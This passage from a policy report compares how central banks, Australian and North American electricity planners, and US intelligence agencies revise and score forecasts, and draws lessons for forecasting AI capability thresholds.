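By August the annual rate was about 3.6%, according to Warsh, so the policymakers' forecast had caught up by June. December's figure would have been more than a percentage point too low. They raised the forecast in two steps, and the second was three times as large as the first. The war with Iran had begun less than three weeks before the March meeting. Two revisions are too few to show whether the participants reacted to it too slowly or could not have foreseen the later rise in energy prices.

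Successive revisions can also go in different directions. The median forecast of 2026 core inflation, which excludes food and energy, fell from 2.6% in September 2025 to 2.5% in December and then rose to 2.7% in March. The FRED Blog compares only September with March, so it shows a small rise but not the fall in December.

The Bank of England had a longer run of misses. In August 2021 it expected inflation to peak at 4.0% at the end of the year and then fall back towards 2%. Inflation reached 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 points above the forecast for that quarter. Bank staff later reran the forecast with actual energy prices, which accounted for about four points of the error. Other countries' export prices accounted for nearly one more point under the Bank's usual assumptions, and staff estimate that these prices added a further two because firms passed on their costs faster than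 normal.

Much of the energy shock came from Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which no review in August 2021 could have anticipated. The later forecast errors are harder to excuse. As the Bank of England acknowledges, its forecasts for inflation and wages two and three years ahead were repeatedly too low after 2022, and energy prices do not explain why. Staff revised the forecasts every quarter, but their models seem to have understated how strongly higher prices would raise wages, which would then raise prices again.

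A simple statistical model that predicts inflation only from past inflation did no better than the Bank. Over 2022–25, inflation averaged 3.9 percentage points above both the model's and the Bank's two-year-ahead forecasts. One-year-ahead forecasts were too low by an average of 3.3 points for the model and 1.9 for the Bank. This suggests that much of the run of errors came from the size of the shocks rather than from a reluctance to revise.

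One scheduled revision did correct a poor assumption quickly. In August 2022, with gas prices at a record high, the Bank's central forecast assumed that energy would stay expensive. The Bank also published a scenario in which prices fell as futures markets expected, and in November it adopted that path for its central forecast. Prices then fell even faster than the markets had expected. Because staff had already worked out the alternative, they could switch to it at the next forecast round.

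The November 2026 forecast contains a large revision that outsiders can follow. The Bank raised its forecast of inflation in the last quarter of 2027 from 2.1% to 4.0%, printed July's figure in brackets beside the new one, and attributed the change to energy prices. Gas futures were about 65% higher than they had been before the July forecast. The interest rate assumed for the end of 2027 had also risen, from 4.2% to 4.9%. Higher rates hold inflation down, so the revision would have been larger if the Bank had kept July's rate assumption.

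An AI company that cuts its computing budget should treat the cut like a change of threshold and also publish the new forecast calculated with the old budget.

### When a threshold comes with a forecast

Central banks have also made promises that resemble if-then commitments. In December 2012 the Fed said it would keep interest rates low at least until unemployment had fallen to a stated level, and the Bank of England set its own threshold in 2013. People deciding on a mortgage want to know when rates might go up, and they can estimate the date from the central bank's unemployment forecast. They may then treat that date as a promise, although the central bank never committed to one.

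Unemployment was a risky choice for the Bank of England because the Bank has tended to forecast it too high. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Office found this pattern in 2015, and the Bank has found that it continued over the following decade. Over 2015–19, unemployment was on average a percentage point lower than the Bank had forecast three years earlier.

An error of that size can move a date a long way. Suppose unemployment is one point above the threshold and the central bank expects it to fall by a third of a point a year, reaching the threshold in three years. If unemployment after three years is one point lower than forecast, it has fallen by two points, or two thirds of a point a year. At that rate, it crossed the threshold after 18 months.

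The central bank must then either raise rates on people who borrowed believing they had three years, or leave rates alone and explain that the threshold ruled out an earlier rise without promising one at that point. The explanation may be correct, and the central bank has kept every promise it made, but people who planned around the forecast will still give less weight to its guidance next time.

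A scheduled revision would reduce the surprise. After a year, unemployment in the example is a third of a point above the threshold. Even if the central bank still assumes the old, slower rate of decline, it now expects unemployment to reach the threshold at month 24 rather than month 36. The forecast error has shrunk from 18 months to six, and borrowers have half a year's warning that rates could rise earlier than they thought.

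A forecasting error moves the date further when the quantity is changing slowly. If unemployment is falling by a third of a point a year, an error of one point moves the date by three years. For a benchmark score that rises by 40 points a year, an error of ten points moves the date by only three months. Dates are therefore hardest to forecast for slow-moving quantities, such as the number of novices who can complete laboratory work with AI's help.

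A central bank can avoid the problem by setting no numerical threshold. Warsh's standard in 2026 was that the committee must be confident that underlying inflation is moving to its goal clearly and fast enough. Because this standard has no threshold for unemployment or inflation to cross ahead of schedule, outsiders can't check whether the committee has applied it consistently.

### The Bernanke review

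In July 2023 the Bank of England's governing body appointed Ben Bernanke, who led the Fed during the 2008 financial crisis, to review its forecasting. A few months later a House of Lords committee said that the Bank had relied too much on inadequate models. *The Bernanke Review* (Aikman and Barwell, 2024) quotes his remit, which was to consider how to forecast and make decisions when big shocks and structural change make the outlook very uncertain, a situation similar to the one AI forecasters face.

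The review came out in April 2024 with 12 recommendations. It found "significant shortcomings" in the Bank's forecasting, according to Pylas's Associated Press report, *Ex-Fed chair Ben Bernanke finds ‘significant shortcomings’*. Bernanke also criticised the forecast for blending the staff's projections with the committee's views. Central Banking's *What is forecasting for?* summarises his concern that the result may be a projection nobody believes in. An AI company could easily produce such a forecast if its researchers proposed one date, its lawyers preferred a later one and it published a date in between.

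Bernanke warned that small quarterly updates may slow the recognition of larger structural changes, according to investingLive's *BoE Gov. Bailey committed to acting on Bernake's recommendations* (2024). Someone who starts from last quarter's forecast will tend to ask what has happened since then, and may never ask whether the forecast still makes sense as a whole. This is a serious objection to frequent checkpoints. A company could partly address it by having some of its forecasters make a new forecast once a year without seeing the previous figure.

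The Bank accepted all 12 recommendations (Bank of England, 2024). The forecast used to represent the committee's "best collective judgement", but now a majority only has to agree that it is a reasonable baseline. Since November 2025 the Bank has also published more about individual members' views (Bank of England, 2025). Staff now prepare more scenarios and check the economy's productive capacity more than once a year.

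According to MNI, Bernanke also wanted the Bank to drop its fan charts and consider publishing its own interest-rate forecast. In November 2026 the Bank still published fan charts, but it no longer used them to show whether it thought inflation was more likely to be above or below its forecast. Its main forecast still assumed the interest rates that markets expected, but it also published simulations of how rates might respond in each scenario.

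The largest break with past practice came in April 2026, when the Bank of England published three scenarios instead of a single forecast because the war with Iran had made energy prices too hard to predict (Reuters, 2026). Inflation rose to a little over 3.5% at the end of the year in the two milder scenarios and passed 6% in early 2027 in the most severe. In February, the Bank had expected inflation to fall to 2.0% by the third quarter, but in April its short-term projection for that quarter was 3.3%.

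Scenarios help a committee to plan, and these probably showed the Bank's uncertainty more honestly than a single projection would have. But a scenario is hard to score without a probability. The Bank could have pointed to the severe scenario if inflation had reached 6%, and to the other two if it had stayed below 4%. By July the Bank had gone back to a central projection. An AI company that publishes fast, medium and slow scenarios at a checkpoint should say how likely it thinks each one is, so that others can later judge whether it was right.

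### How the Bank scores itself

Bernanke recommended that staff identify their significant errors and explain where they came from. In January 2026 the Bank responded by publishing an evaluation of its forecasts of inflation, economic growth, wages and unemployment over 2015–25. The table shows typical errors (root mean squared errors, which give extra weight to large misses) for forecasts one year ahead. The last column divides the error of a simple model, which uses only each variable's own past values, by the Bank's error, so a figure above 1 means the Bank did better.

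| | Error 2015–19 (percentage points) | Error 2022–25 (percentage points) | Simple model's error relative to the Bank's, 2015–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.6 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Economic growth | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Wage growth | 0.9 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The Bank concludes that none of the alternatives it considered would have beaten its forecasts over the decade. That is fair for inflation and growth one year ahead, but generous for unemployment, where the simple model was more accurate up to a year ahead. The Bank attributes part of this gap to the government's repeated extensions of its pandemic furlough scheme, though it also made large errors at other times. The Bank's large staff and decades of data improved its inflation and growth forecasts mostly over the first year. Two and three years ahead, those forecasts were about as accurate as the simple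 model's.

The Bank also tested whether its forecasts made good use of the information available at the time. The inflation forecasts mostly passed. Unemployment forecasts did worst, and past revisions to them helped to predict later ones.

Several features of this exercise would be easy to copy. Staff compared the Bank's forecasts only with models that used the data available at the time, so the models did not benefit from hindsight. They separated errors that came from outside assumptions, such as energy prices, from errors in their own reasoning. They also published the code and data so that outsiders can repeat the scoring, which matters because the Bank was evaluating its own forecasts.

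Scoring a forecast also requires choosing which version of the outcome to use. UK statisticians revise growth figures but never inflation figures. Since August 2021, the Bank's estimates of current growth have on average matched the first official figures but been 0.9 points lower than later ones. METR's corrections to its time horizons create the same problem for AI. A company should say in advance whether it will score its forecast against the first published result or a corrected one, since otherwise it can pick whichever looks better.

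### What does not carry over to AI

Central banks have far more history to learn from than AI forecasters do. The Bank's quarterly data go back to 1987, and its fan charts draw on more than 20 years of its own errors. Inflation also remains measurable over time, while the hardest level of FrontierMath lasted little more than a year. An AI forecaster who wanted to base a range of dates on past errors would have few to use, and many of them would concern tests that nobody runs any more.

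A central bank also learns every month whether inflation is close to its forecast, while a company crosses a given capability threshold only once. Even central banks must wait years to check long-range forecasts. The Bank made 17 quarterly forecasts between August 2021 and August 2025, but by August 2025 it could check the three-year-ahead predictions from only five of them. A company that forecasts one dangerous capability 18 months out will learn almost nothing about its accuracy before the date arrives. It would do better to forecast next quarter's test scores as well, and to check those forecasts against the results.

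Central banks and AI companies also have different incentives. Central banks care how their forecasts look, and a forecast of low inflation may help keep wage demands down, but they don't make more money by predicting events too early or too late. An AI company that forecasts a later date for a dangerous capability can postpone spending on safeguards. If it is raising money, it may instead prefer to tell investors that powerful models are close. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive is stronger, so they can't simply correct for the bias.

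The Bank of England forecasts UK inflation, but the Office for National Statistics measures it, and the Bank has to accept the result even when it contradicts the forecast. An AI company usually runs the tests of its own forecasts, and it often decides which test to use, how hard to push the model, and when to publish the score. It can therefore revise a forecast on time every quarter and still control the evidence that would show the forecast to be wrong.

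## How electricity grid forecasts set off legal duties

In eastern and southern Australia, a forecast that electricity will run short can start a legal process that ends with retailers having to hold enough supply contracts. A central bank's forecast of high inflation, by contrast, doesn't oblige anyone to raise interest rates. Grid planners forecast shortages years ahead because power stations and transmission lines take years to build, and once a shortage is obvious, it is usually too late to build anything that would prevent it.

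### From a demand forecast to an expected shortage

Planners call such a forecast an adequacy assessment. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the power system in that part of the country, publishes one every August. The method in AEMO's *2026 Electricity Statement of Opportunities* (2026) has five main steps:

1. Forecast demand. AEMO estimates how much electricity each region will use. It includes a typical yearly peak, which demand should exceed one year in two, and a more extreme peak, which demand should exceed one year in ten.
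2. List the supply. AEMO counts existing plants until the closure dates their owners have given, and adds new projects that are far enough along. It doesn't take developers' dates at face value. It assumes that committed projects will be six months late and that less advanced "anticipated" projects will be at least a year late.
3. Simulate many years. Thousands of simulations combine weather patterns from 24 reference years with plant breakdowns and maintenance.
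4. Work out the shortage. In some simulations demand exceeds supply and customers lose power. AEMO takes a weighted average of the missing energy across all the simulations, which gives the *expected unserved energy*.
5. Compare the result with the standard. Expected unserved energy should be no more than 0.002% of the energy a region demands in a financial year. A stricter interim limit of 0.0006% applies to the retailers' obligation until 30 June 2028.

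North American planners mostly use *loss-of-load expectation*, the average number of days a year when some customers lose power because supply falls short. The usual limit is one day in ten years, or 0.1 day a year.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose a region uses 10 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, and its planners simulate ten equally likely years.

| Simulated years | Days with a shortage | Hours of shortage | Energy not supplied |
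|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of the ten | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The ninth | 1 | 3 | 300 MWh |
| The tenth | 2 | 5 | 1,700 MWh |
| Average per year | 0.3 | 0.8 | 200 MWh |

The average shortage of 200 MWh is 0.002% of the region's demand, so the region just meets the Australian standard. But 0.3 days a year is three times the usual North American limit. If instead the only shortage in the ten years is one day on which customers go without 10,000 MWh, the region exactly meets the North American limit but has five times the shortage the Australian standard allows.

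In Texas, comparing supply with demand only at the summer peak would miss a forecast shortage. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the continent's grid, also compares each area's supply at the yearly peak with expected demand. According to NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026), Texas will have 30.8% more supply than peak demand in summer 2029, and needs only 13.8%. But the simulations show 3.64 hours of shortage that year, above NERC's limit of 2.4 hours (24 hours in ten years), because the risk has moved from the time of highest demand to the evening, when solar panels produce little.

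In AEMO's 2026 simulations, a region exactly at the 0.002% limit has a large shortage (for example, losing 10% of average demand for nine hours) about one year in five. A forecast that exceeds the standard therefore doesn't mean a blackout is coming, and one summer without a shortage is weak evidence that the forecast was wrong.

### Three yearly forecasts

| | North America | European Union | Eastern and southern Australia |
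|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | NERC | ENTSO-E, the association of grid operators | AEMO |
| Years covered | Ten | Up to ten | Ten |
| Newest edition | Data from July 2025, published January 2026 | Submitted December 2025, approved with changes April 2026 | Data from 1 July 2026, published 25 August 2026 |
| Main use | Warns regulators and grid operators | Helps governments justify paying for spare capacity | Can start the retailers' obligation |

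US federal rules require NERC to report every year, or more often if the energy regulator orders it. In the newest edition, 13 of 23 areas face difficulties meeting demand over the next ten years. NERC rates an area as high risk if it misses its own official target, or if the simulations show more than 2.4 hours of shortage a year or more than 0.002% of energy unserved. The rating does not itself require anyone to build a power station.

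NERC published its forecast six months after collecting the data in July 2025. That same month, the federal regulator approved a fast track for new power stations in the area served by MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States. The fast-track projects came too late for NERC's model, and NERC rated the area as high risk from 2028. NERC noted that the projects would remove the forecast shortfall in reserves if developers built them as planned. The next edition, which uses data from July 2026, will include these projects.

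In Europe, an outside body checks the forecast before it becomes official. ENTSO-E submits its yearly European Resource Adequacy Assessment (ERAA) to ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. In a letter to ENTSO-E, ACER (2026) said its legal role was to "approve or amend" the assessment. It can therefore correct a forecast itself instead of sending it back, as it did with the 2025 edition. ACER's *Amendments to ERAA 2025 Report* (2026) removed the upper end of ENTSO-E's range of results. ACER also complained of persistent gaps in the method and of last-minute changes.

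The check matters because governments use the assessment to decide whether they need a capacity mechanism, a scheme that pays plant owners to keep capacity available. ACER's *Decision No 06/2026* (2026) calls the assessment an "objective basis" for such decisions. An assessment that exaggerates a shortage could justify unnecessary payments. But checking takes time. ACER approved the 2024 edition in August 2025, its second approval in a row, and the 2025 edition in April 2026.

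AEMO must publish an off-cycle update "as soon as practicable" when new information materially changes its supply or demand projections, according to AEMO's *Update to the 2023 Electricity Statement of Opportunities* (2024). That update followed a one-year delay to a transmission line between New South Wales and South Australia and the closure or mothballing of several generators. It used information up to 16 April and was published in May. An earlier update, prompted by the possible early closure of the Eraring power station, used information up to 18 February 2022 and came out in April (AEMO's *Update to 2021 Electricity Statement of Opportunities* (2022)). These early revisions took one or two months, even with a working model and experienced staff. Under the rule, AEMO judges which changes are material, so an outsider can't always tell in advance whether news will trigger an update.

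### Australia's two-stage obligation

The Retailer Reliability Obligation began on 1 July 2019. It makes retailers buy contracts ahead of a forecast shortage, which gives generators income they can use to build or maintain plants. AEMC's *National Electricity Rules Chapter 4A* (2020) contains the detailed procedure. The AEMC, the commission that writes the market's rules, has since amended parts of it, but the basic sequence is as follows:

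1. AEMO forecasts a gap, meaning expected unserved energy above the limit, a little over three years ahead. It must ask the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) to consider making a legal order called a reliability instrument.
2. The AER has two months to decide. It may consider only whether AEMO made material errors, relied on inaccurate assumptions that affected the result, or failed to make reasonable efforts to follow the forecasting guidelines.
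3. If the AER makes the instrument, retailers are on notice that they may need contracts. Certain large generators must offer contracts for sale, so that retailers have something to buy.
4. AEMO forecasts the same period again in time for a decision about one year ahead. If the gap has gone, AEMO tells the AER within five business days and the process ends. If the gap remains, AEMO requests a second instrument.
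5. If the AER makes the second instrument, retailers must hold enough contracts, on a set day about a year before the gap, to cover their share of the peak demand expected one year in two. They then report their contracts to the AER.

The AER can't substitute its own forecast for AEMO's or change the instrument AEMO has requested, as it explained in an early decision. This keeps its decisions quick and predictable, but a forecast without errors can still turn out badly wrong, and the AER has no power to reject it for that.

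The rules also prevent retailers from meeting the duty with contracts that offer little protection, by giving each contract a "firmness factor" between zero and one. A retailer whose share of the peak is 100 megawatts (MW) could meet the duty with 80 MW of contracts with a factor of 1 and 40 MW with a factor of 0.5, which together count as 100 MW. Buyers that use no more than 10 gigawatt-hours a year are exempt.

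AEMO can only request a second instrument if the AER or a minister has made a first one for the same region and period. A later forecast can therefore cancel the duty or let it go ahead, but can't create it for a gap that nobody identified three years earlier. The Australian Energy Council, which represents the industry, calls this a "double gate". Companies are invited to fix the shortage themselves at the first gate, and retailers must act at the second if theVshortage remains (Australian Energy Council (2022)).

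Ministers can also make the first instrument directly. The council says only an objective forecast should start the process, and it argued in 2020 that South Australia's use of this power would raise costs. A minister can respond to things a model leaves out, but retailers can't predict a minister's decision from AEMO's forecast.

The date on which retailers must hold contracts has also been disputed. In 2024 the AEMC recommended moving it from a year before the gap to the start of the gap. This would reduce costs and let retailers count contracts with newly committed projects, according to AEMC's *Review of the RRO* (2024). AEMO and the AER opposed the change because retailers would have less reason to sign contracts early (AEMC's *Review of the operation of the Retailer Reliability Obligation* (2024)). An early deadline gives generators more time to respond but also makes retailers pay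 to cover gaps that might disappear from a later forecast.

### One second-stage order out of twelve

Records from AEMO and the AER show at least 12 cases in which the AER or a minister made a first instrument for a region. Only one is known to have reached the second stage.

| Forecast gap | What happened |
|---|---|
| South Australia, early 2022, 2023 and 2025 | First instruments revoked |
| New South Wales, early 2024 and summer 2025–26 | First instruments revoked |
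| South Australia, early 2024 | Second instrument made |
| New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia, summer 2026–27 | Gaps no longer forecast in 2025 |
| New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia, summer 2027–28 | Gaps no longer forecast in August 2026 |

In the one case that reached the second stage, retailers in South Australia had to report the contracts they held on 6 January 2023, a year before the forecast gap. The AER checks contracts against actual demand only if the conditions in the instrument are met. They were not met in early 2024 (AEMO's *Reliability Instrument Requests*), so as far as these records show, the obligation has never been fully tested.

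This could mean that the obligation works well or that the forecaster keeps raising false alarms. The obligation is meant to prevent gaps, so if the first warning persuades companies to build or keep plants, the second forecast should show no gap. We can't tell from the number of cancelled instruments which explanation is right. An AI company that sped up work on a safeguard after a warning would also struggle to show that the warning had been right.

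South Australia's gap for summer 2026–27 shows that changing the limit can trigger a legal duty even when the rest of the forecast stays the same. In September 2023 AEMO reissued its forecast from the month before, changing only the end date of the stricter interim limit, from 2025 to 2028 (AEMO's *Updated ESOO formalises investment needs in South Australia*). That change alone required AEMO to request a reliability instrument. The gap was 205 MW, about 6.5% of the typical yearly peak of 3,137 MW (AER's *South Australia 2026-27 T-3 reliability instrument* (2023)). The AER asked for comments, received none, and made the instrument exactly two months after the request.

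By August 2025 the forecast gap had grown to 390 MW, and AEMO planned to ask for the second instrument, according to Mining Weekly's *Investments keep Australia's grid reliability on track despite coal closures*. The forecast assumed that the Torrens Island B power station (600 MW) would close as scheduled, although its owner, AGL, already had a deal in principle with the state government to keep it open for two more years. Once the delay was confirmed, AEMO (2025) published an off-cycle update on 1 October. The gap disappeared and AEMO dropped its request. The early update saved retailers from a duty based on an outdated closure date, but the deal to keep the power station open closed the gap. The forecast may have encouraged that deal, even though the contract duty never took effect.

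A gap that appears late is harder to deal with. AEMO found no gap for 2029–30 in its 2026 forecast, partly because it counted about 26 gigawatts of anticipated projects that were not yet committed. Without them, it would have requested first instruments for Queensland and New South Wales. If too many of these projects fall through, AEMO won't be able to impose the contract duty for 2029–30, because nobody will have made a first instrument. It will have to rely more on emergency reserves.

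The obligation may not last. According to the AER, a review of the electricity market recommended phasing it out. In December 2025, every energy minister except Queensland's agreed in principle to the review's core recommendations (WattClarity's *Final Nelson Review report and ministerial communique released* (2025)).

### When demand forecasts are wrong

Data centres have caused the largest recent revisions to grid forecasts. In NERC's 2024 forecast, PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, expected electricity use in its region to grow by 2.3% a year over ten years. A year later it expected 4.8%, which raises total growth over the decade from about 26% to 60%. Across North America, the expected ten-year increase in summer peak demand rose from 132 GW to 224 GW in one year.

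Based on those figures, NERC expects PJM to fall short by 3,251 MWh in 2027 and 67,581 MWh in 2029, about 21 times as much. The expected 9.97 hours of shortage in 2029 is about four times NERC's limit.

PJM and the Texas grid operator revised their forecasts again after NERC had collected its data. Both lowered their near-term demand forecasts because some large projects had slowed or failed to appear, and raised their long-term forecasts because requests to connect in later years kept rising. A single growth rate would hide these opposite changes. Planners need the near-term forecast to decide whether to keep an old plant open next winter, and the long-term forecast to decide whether to build a new one.

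Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026), in *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, argue that the risk may be less severe than NERC found. They point to new power stations that will probably connect, supplies from neighbouring regions, and demand forecasts that can be too high. Some later data support them. After submitting its figures to NERC, PJM added 8.3 GW to the summer capacity it expects from its most advanced projects over the next seven years. But local opposition and problems with permits, supply chains and financing have slowed or stopped many of these projects, so the new supply is uncertain too.

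Australian data show why planners can't simply add up connection requests. AEMO considered 225 known data-centre projects in 2026 and found that more than 40% of projects since 2025 had dropped out or gone backwards in the connection process. It also assumes that established data centres will use only about half the capacity they have reserved. Even after these adjustments, it expects data centres' electricity use to rise from 5 to about 34 terawatt-hours a year within a decade.

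PJM also overestimated demand for years after the 2008 recession, and customers paid for capacity that the region did not need. PJM buys capacity, meaning promises from owners to have their plants available, in an auction normally held about three years ahead. In smaller auctions closer to the date, it can buy more if its demand forecast has risen, or release some if the forecast has fallen.

After a grid operator has bought capacity, later auctions are better at reducing a surplus than at filling a gap. Suppose an operator buys 1,000 MW for a year at $100 per MW per day, and a later forecast shows that it needs only 900 MW. Keeping the extra 100 MW would waste $3.65 million, but selling it back at $40 would cut the loss to $2.19 million. If the first forecast was too low, the operator can offer a higher price. But if new plants take four years to build, an auction held one year ahead can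 attract only plants that already exist or are nearly finished.

### Paying for too much or too little

Customers pay for surplus capacity every year, whereas shortages cause large losses on a few days. Suppose a spare plant costs $10 million a year to keep available, and customers lose $40,000 for every megawatt-hour they go without. In the ten-year example, the average shortage was 200 MWh a year, a loss of $8 million, so even a plant that prevented all of it would cost more than it saved. If a revised forecast doubles the expected shortage to 400 MWh a year, the plant saves more than it costs once it prevents more than 250 MWh a year.

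Reliability standards therefore allow some shortage. How much they allow is a judgement about cost, which people can change. The panel that sets Australia's standard has recommended raising the limit from 0.002% to 0.003% starting in July 2028, which would allow 50% more expected shortage. AEMO warns that its emergency measures would have more shortage to cover under a looser limit.

The two errors also affect different people. Customers pay for a surplus through slightly higher bills, which few of them will trace to a forecast, whereas a blackout is immediately visible and planners get blamed for it. Planners therefore have a reason to forecast too much demand. An AI company's interest in putting off spending on safeguards gives it a reason to forecast too low.

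Australia's two stages limit the harm from an early false alarm. The first instrument requires some generators to offer contracts but does not force retailers to buy them. If every first warning had created a full duty, retailers would have needed contracts for at least 11 gaps that never reached the second stage. The drawback of waiting is that action stays voluntary for about two years after the first warning, and new contracts signed in the one year that remains can do little to get a large plant built.

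### A fixed standard and a moving forecast

The obligation works because people can compare a changing forecast with a fixed limit. AEMO's forecasts changed repeatedly between 2023 and 2026, but the limit stayed at 0.002% of demand. Planners can also measure both demand and the energy that customers did not receive. By contrast, AI capability thresholds rarely have an agreed unit, and careful evaluators may disagree about whether a model has reached a given threshold.

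Even the electricity standard can change, and in September 2023 a change created a duty for South Australia's retailers. The AEMC extended the interim limit publicly, and AEMO issued an update that changed nothing else, so everyone could see that the duty came from the new limit rather than from new evidence about demand. In 2026 AEMO checked its forecast against both the current 0.002% limit and the proposed 0.003% limit, and found that the gaps would begin in the same years under both. A company that changed a capability threshold could likewise check its forecast against both the old and new thresholds.

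Like central banks, electricity planners have far more past results to learn from than AI forecasters do. The remedies also differ. A retailer facing a gap can buy a contract from a generator that already has a plant or knows how to build one. An AI company facing the second stage of a similar duty might need a safeguard that nobody has built yet, and a legal deadline would not make the research more likely to succeed. In that case, the duty would have to include something the company can always do, such as delaying the model.

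## How intelligence estimates are revised and explained

US intelligence agencies also forecast for people who have to act years ahead, but most of their major forecasts are not scheduled for revision. A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the agencies' most authoritative joint judgement on a question such as when a country could build a nuclear weapon. It usually remains in place until someone asks for a new one or the agencies have to reopen it because of new evidence. During the Cold War, the agencies forecast Soviet military strength almost every year, and the results show how much regular revision can achieve.

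### From request to approval

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the agencies. ODNI's *Iran* (2007), the public summary of an estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, describes how they produce an NIE:

1. A senior official or a leader in Congress asks for the estimate, or the National Intelligence Council (NIC), which manages NIEs, decides to write one.
2. The NIC's officer for the subject drafts terms of reference, which set the questions, the drafters and the schedule. The agencies comment on them.
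3. One or more analysts write a draft, and the NIC criticises it.
4. Representatives of the agencies go through the text line by line and say how confident they are in each main judgement. The clandestine service checks that nobody has withdrawn or seriously questioned the sources.
5. The heads of the agencies approve the text, and officials brief the president on it.

All this normally takes at least several months, which makes small revisions expensive.

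Since 2021 the law has required the Director of National Intelligence to send Congress the Annual Threat Assessment, a report on worldwide threats, by the first Monday in February each year. It covers many more subjects than an NIE, in much less depth. Directors gave Congress similar yearly statements before the law required them. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, points out that the 2012 statement repeated the previous year's passage on Iran's nuclear intentions almost word for word. The list of subjects can change, though. The 2025 edition left out climate change, which earlier editions had covered, so readers could not tell from it whether the agencies still held their earlier view.

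### What "likely" means

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, ties words to probabilities.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence, unlike probability, describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst can call an event very unlikely and have low confidence in that judgement because the sources are poor. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, since readers confuse them. The 2007 Iran estimate, written before that version of the directive, combined the two when it gave late 2009 "with moderate confidence" as the earliest date for a technical milestone and added that this was "very unlikely".

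Readers can also miss a revision when a forecast is given only in words. If analysts raise a probability from 56% to 79%, they still call the event "likely", but a rise from 54% to 56% changes the term. An AI company that forecasts in words should publish the numbers too.

### Cuba in 1962

On 19 September 1962, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. According to the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), they saw that missiles there would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage. But they thought that deploying them would break with past Soviet behaviour, and that Soviet leaders knew an offensive base might provoke the United States to intervene. On 14 October, 25 days later, an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

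The estimate was the agencies' third on Cuba in about six months, after one in March and a CIA update in August. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted it, wrote in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that the analysts had no evidence of the missiles when they finished. The CIA's inspector general later found eight reports that could be related to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of these should have made analysts stop and think, but they all arrived after the estimate was finished.

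Kent's office did not reopen the estimate when new reports came in. It normally reopened one only if the subject was important at the time and firm new evidence pointed to a significant departure from the earlier judgement. Evidence that would only change a "probably" to an "almost certainly" was not enough. The agencies produced 50 to 80 estimates a year, and Kent feared that a lower threshold would mean revising them almost daily. Officials also received new reports separately, as current intelligence.

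Kent argued that the reports would have justified only softer wording, which would not have moved the government to drastic action. He was probably right, but officials also make smaller decisions, such as whether to send another reconnaissance flight. A rise in the estimated probability from, say, 10% to 25% might be enough to justify one of those. An AI company could likewise set a low threshold for running an extra test and a higher one for starting work on an expensive safeguard.

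A revision in early October might not have changed the conclusion. The analysts assumed that Soviet leaders understood how angry Americans were about Cuba's communist government. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, finds no sign in Kent's account that anyone challenged this assumption. The CIA's director, John McCone, had said on 10 August that the Soviet Union would take the risk.

### The yearly Soviet estimates

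In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff compares the yearly forecasts with what the Soviet Union built. The table uses his figures for launchers of intercontinental missiles, which could reach the United States from Soviet territory.

| Date of estimate | Forecast number | Target date | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 | Mid-1961 | 4 |
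| June 1961 | Up to 400 | Mid-1964 | 209 |
| October 1963 | 400–700 | Mid-1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 | Mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 | Mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 | Mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Satellite photographs ended the first run of errors in 1961 by showing that the Soviet Union had deployed only a handful of missiles. That September, the agencies issued a much lower estimate than the one from June, without waiting for the next yearly edition.

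Analysts then forecast too few Soviet missiles for most of the decade. They usually knew how many the Soviet Union had, and their forecasts for the next year or two were fairly accurate. Their longer forecasts assumed that Soviet leaders wanted little more than enough missiles to deter an attack. The United States also wanted deterrence, and had decided that it needed more than 1,000 missiles.

In 1964 the analysts kept the previous year's range of 400–700 but moved the target date from 1969 to 1970. In 1965 they raised both ends of the range for 1970 by 100, which closed about an eighth of the gap between its midpoint and the number the Soviet Union reached.

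Disagreement between the agencies did not expose the error. The Air Force usually forecast more missiles than the CIA did, but even its 1964 range stopped at 900. According to the Wilson Center, the drafting office usually pushed for consensus. Yearly revision corrected the starting point, as it would for an AI forecaster who underestimates growth, but it did not remove an assumption that all the agencies shared. That assumption mattered most for the number of missiles five years ahead, which weapons planners needed to know.

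Regular revision worked better when analysts could watch construction. In 1960, they forecast a final total of 250 launchers for shorter-range missiles, which were mostly aimed at targets in Europe and Asia. They raised this to 275–300 in June 1961, 350–450 that September, 550–650 in July 1962 and 700–750 in March 1963. The total reached 709, but about 600 launchers were already complete and another 75 under construction by the time of the last forecast. Four upward revisions in a row should have led someone to ask why the forecasts were repeatedly too low.

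From the mid-1970s the agencies mostly erred in the other direction. Every edition from 1974 to 1986 overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces. One forecast gave a date when Soviet missiles would seriously threaten America's land-based Minuteman missiles, so it closely resembles a forecast of an AI capability threshold.

| When the agencies made the forecast | When they expected a high threat |
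|---|---|
| 1973 edition | By 1982 |
| Late 1974 | 1981–85 |
| 1978 | 1980–81 |
| 1984–85 edition | Early 1990s |

The agencies brought the date forward in 1978 because Soviet missiles had performed better than expected in tests. They later found they had overestimated the missiles' accuracy. A planner who followed the 1978 revision was therefore worse informed than one who kept the 1974 forecast.

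### Scoring the forecasts

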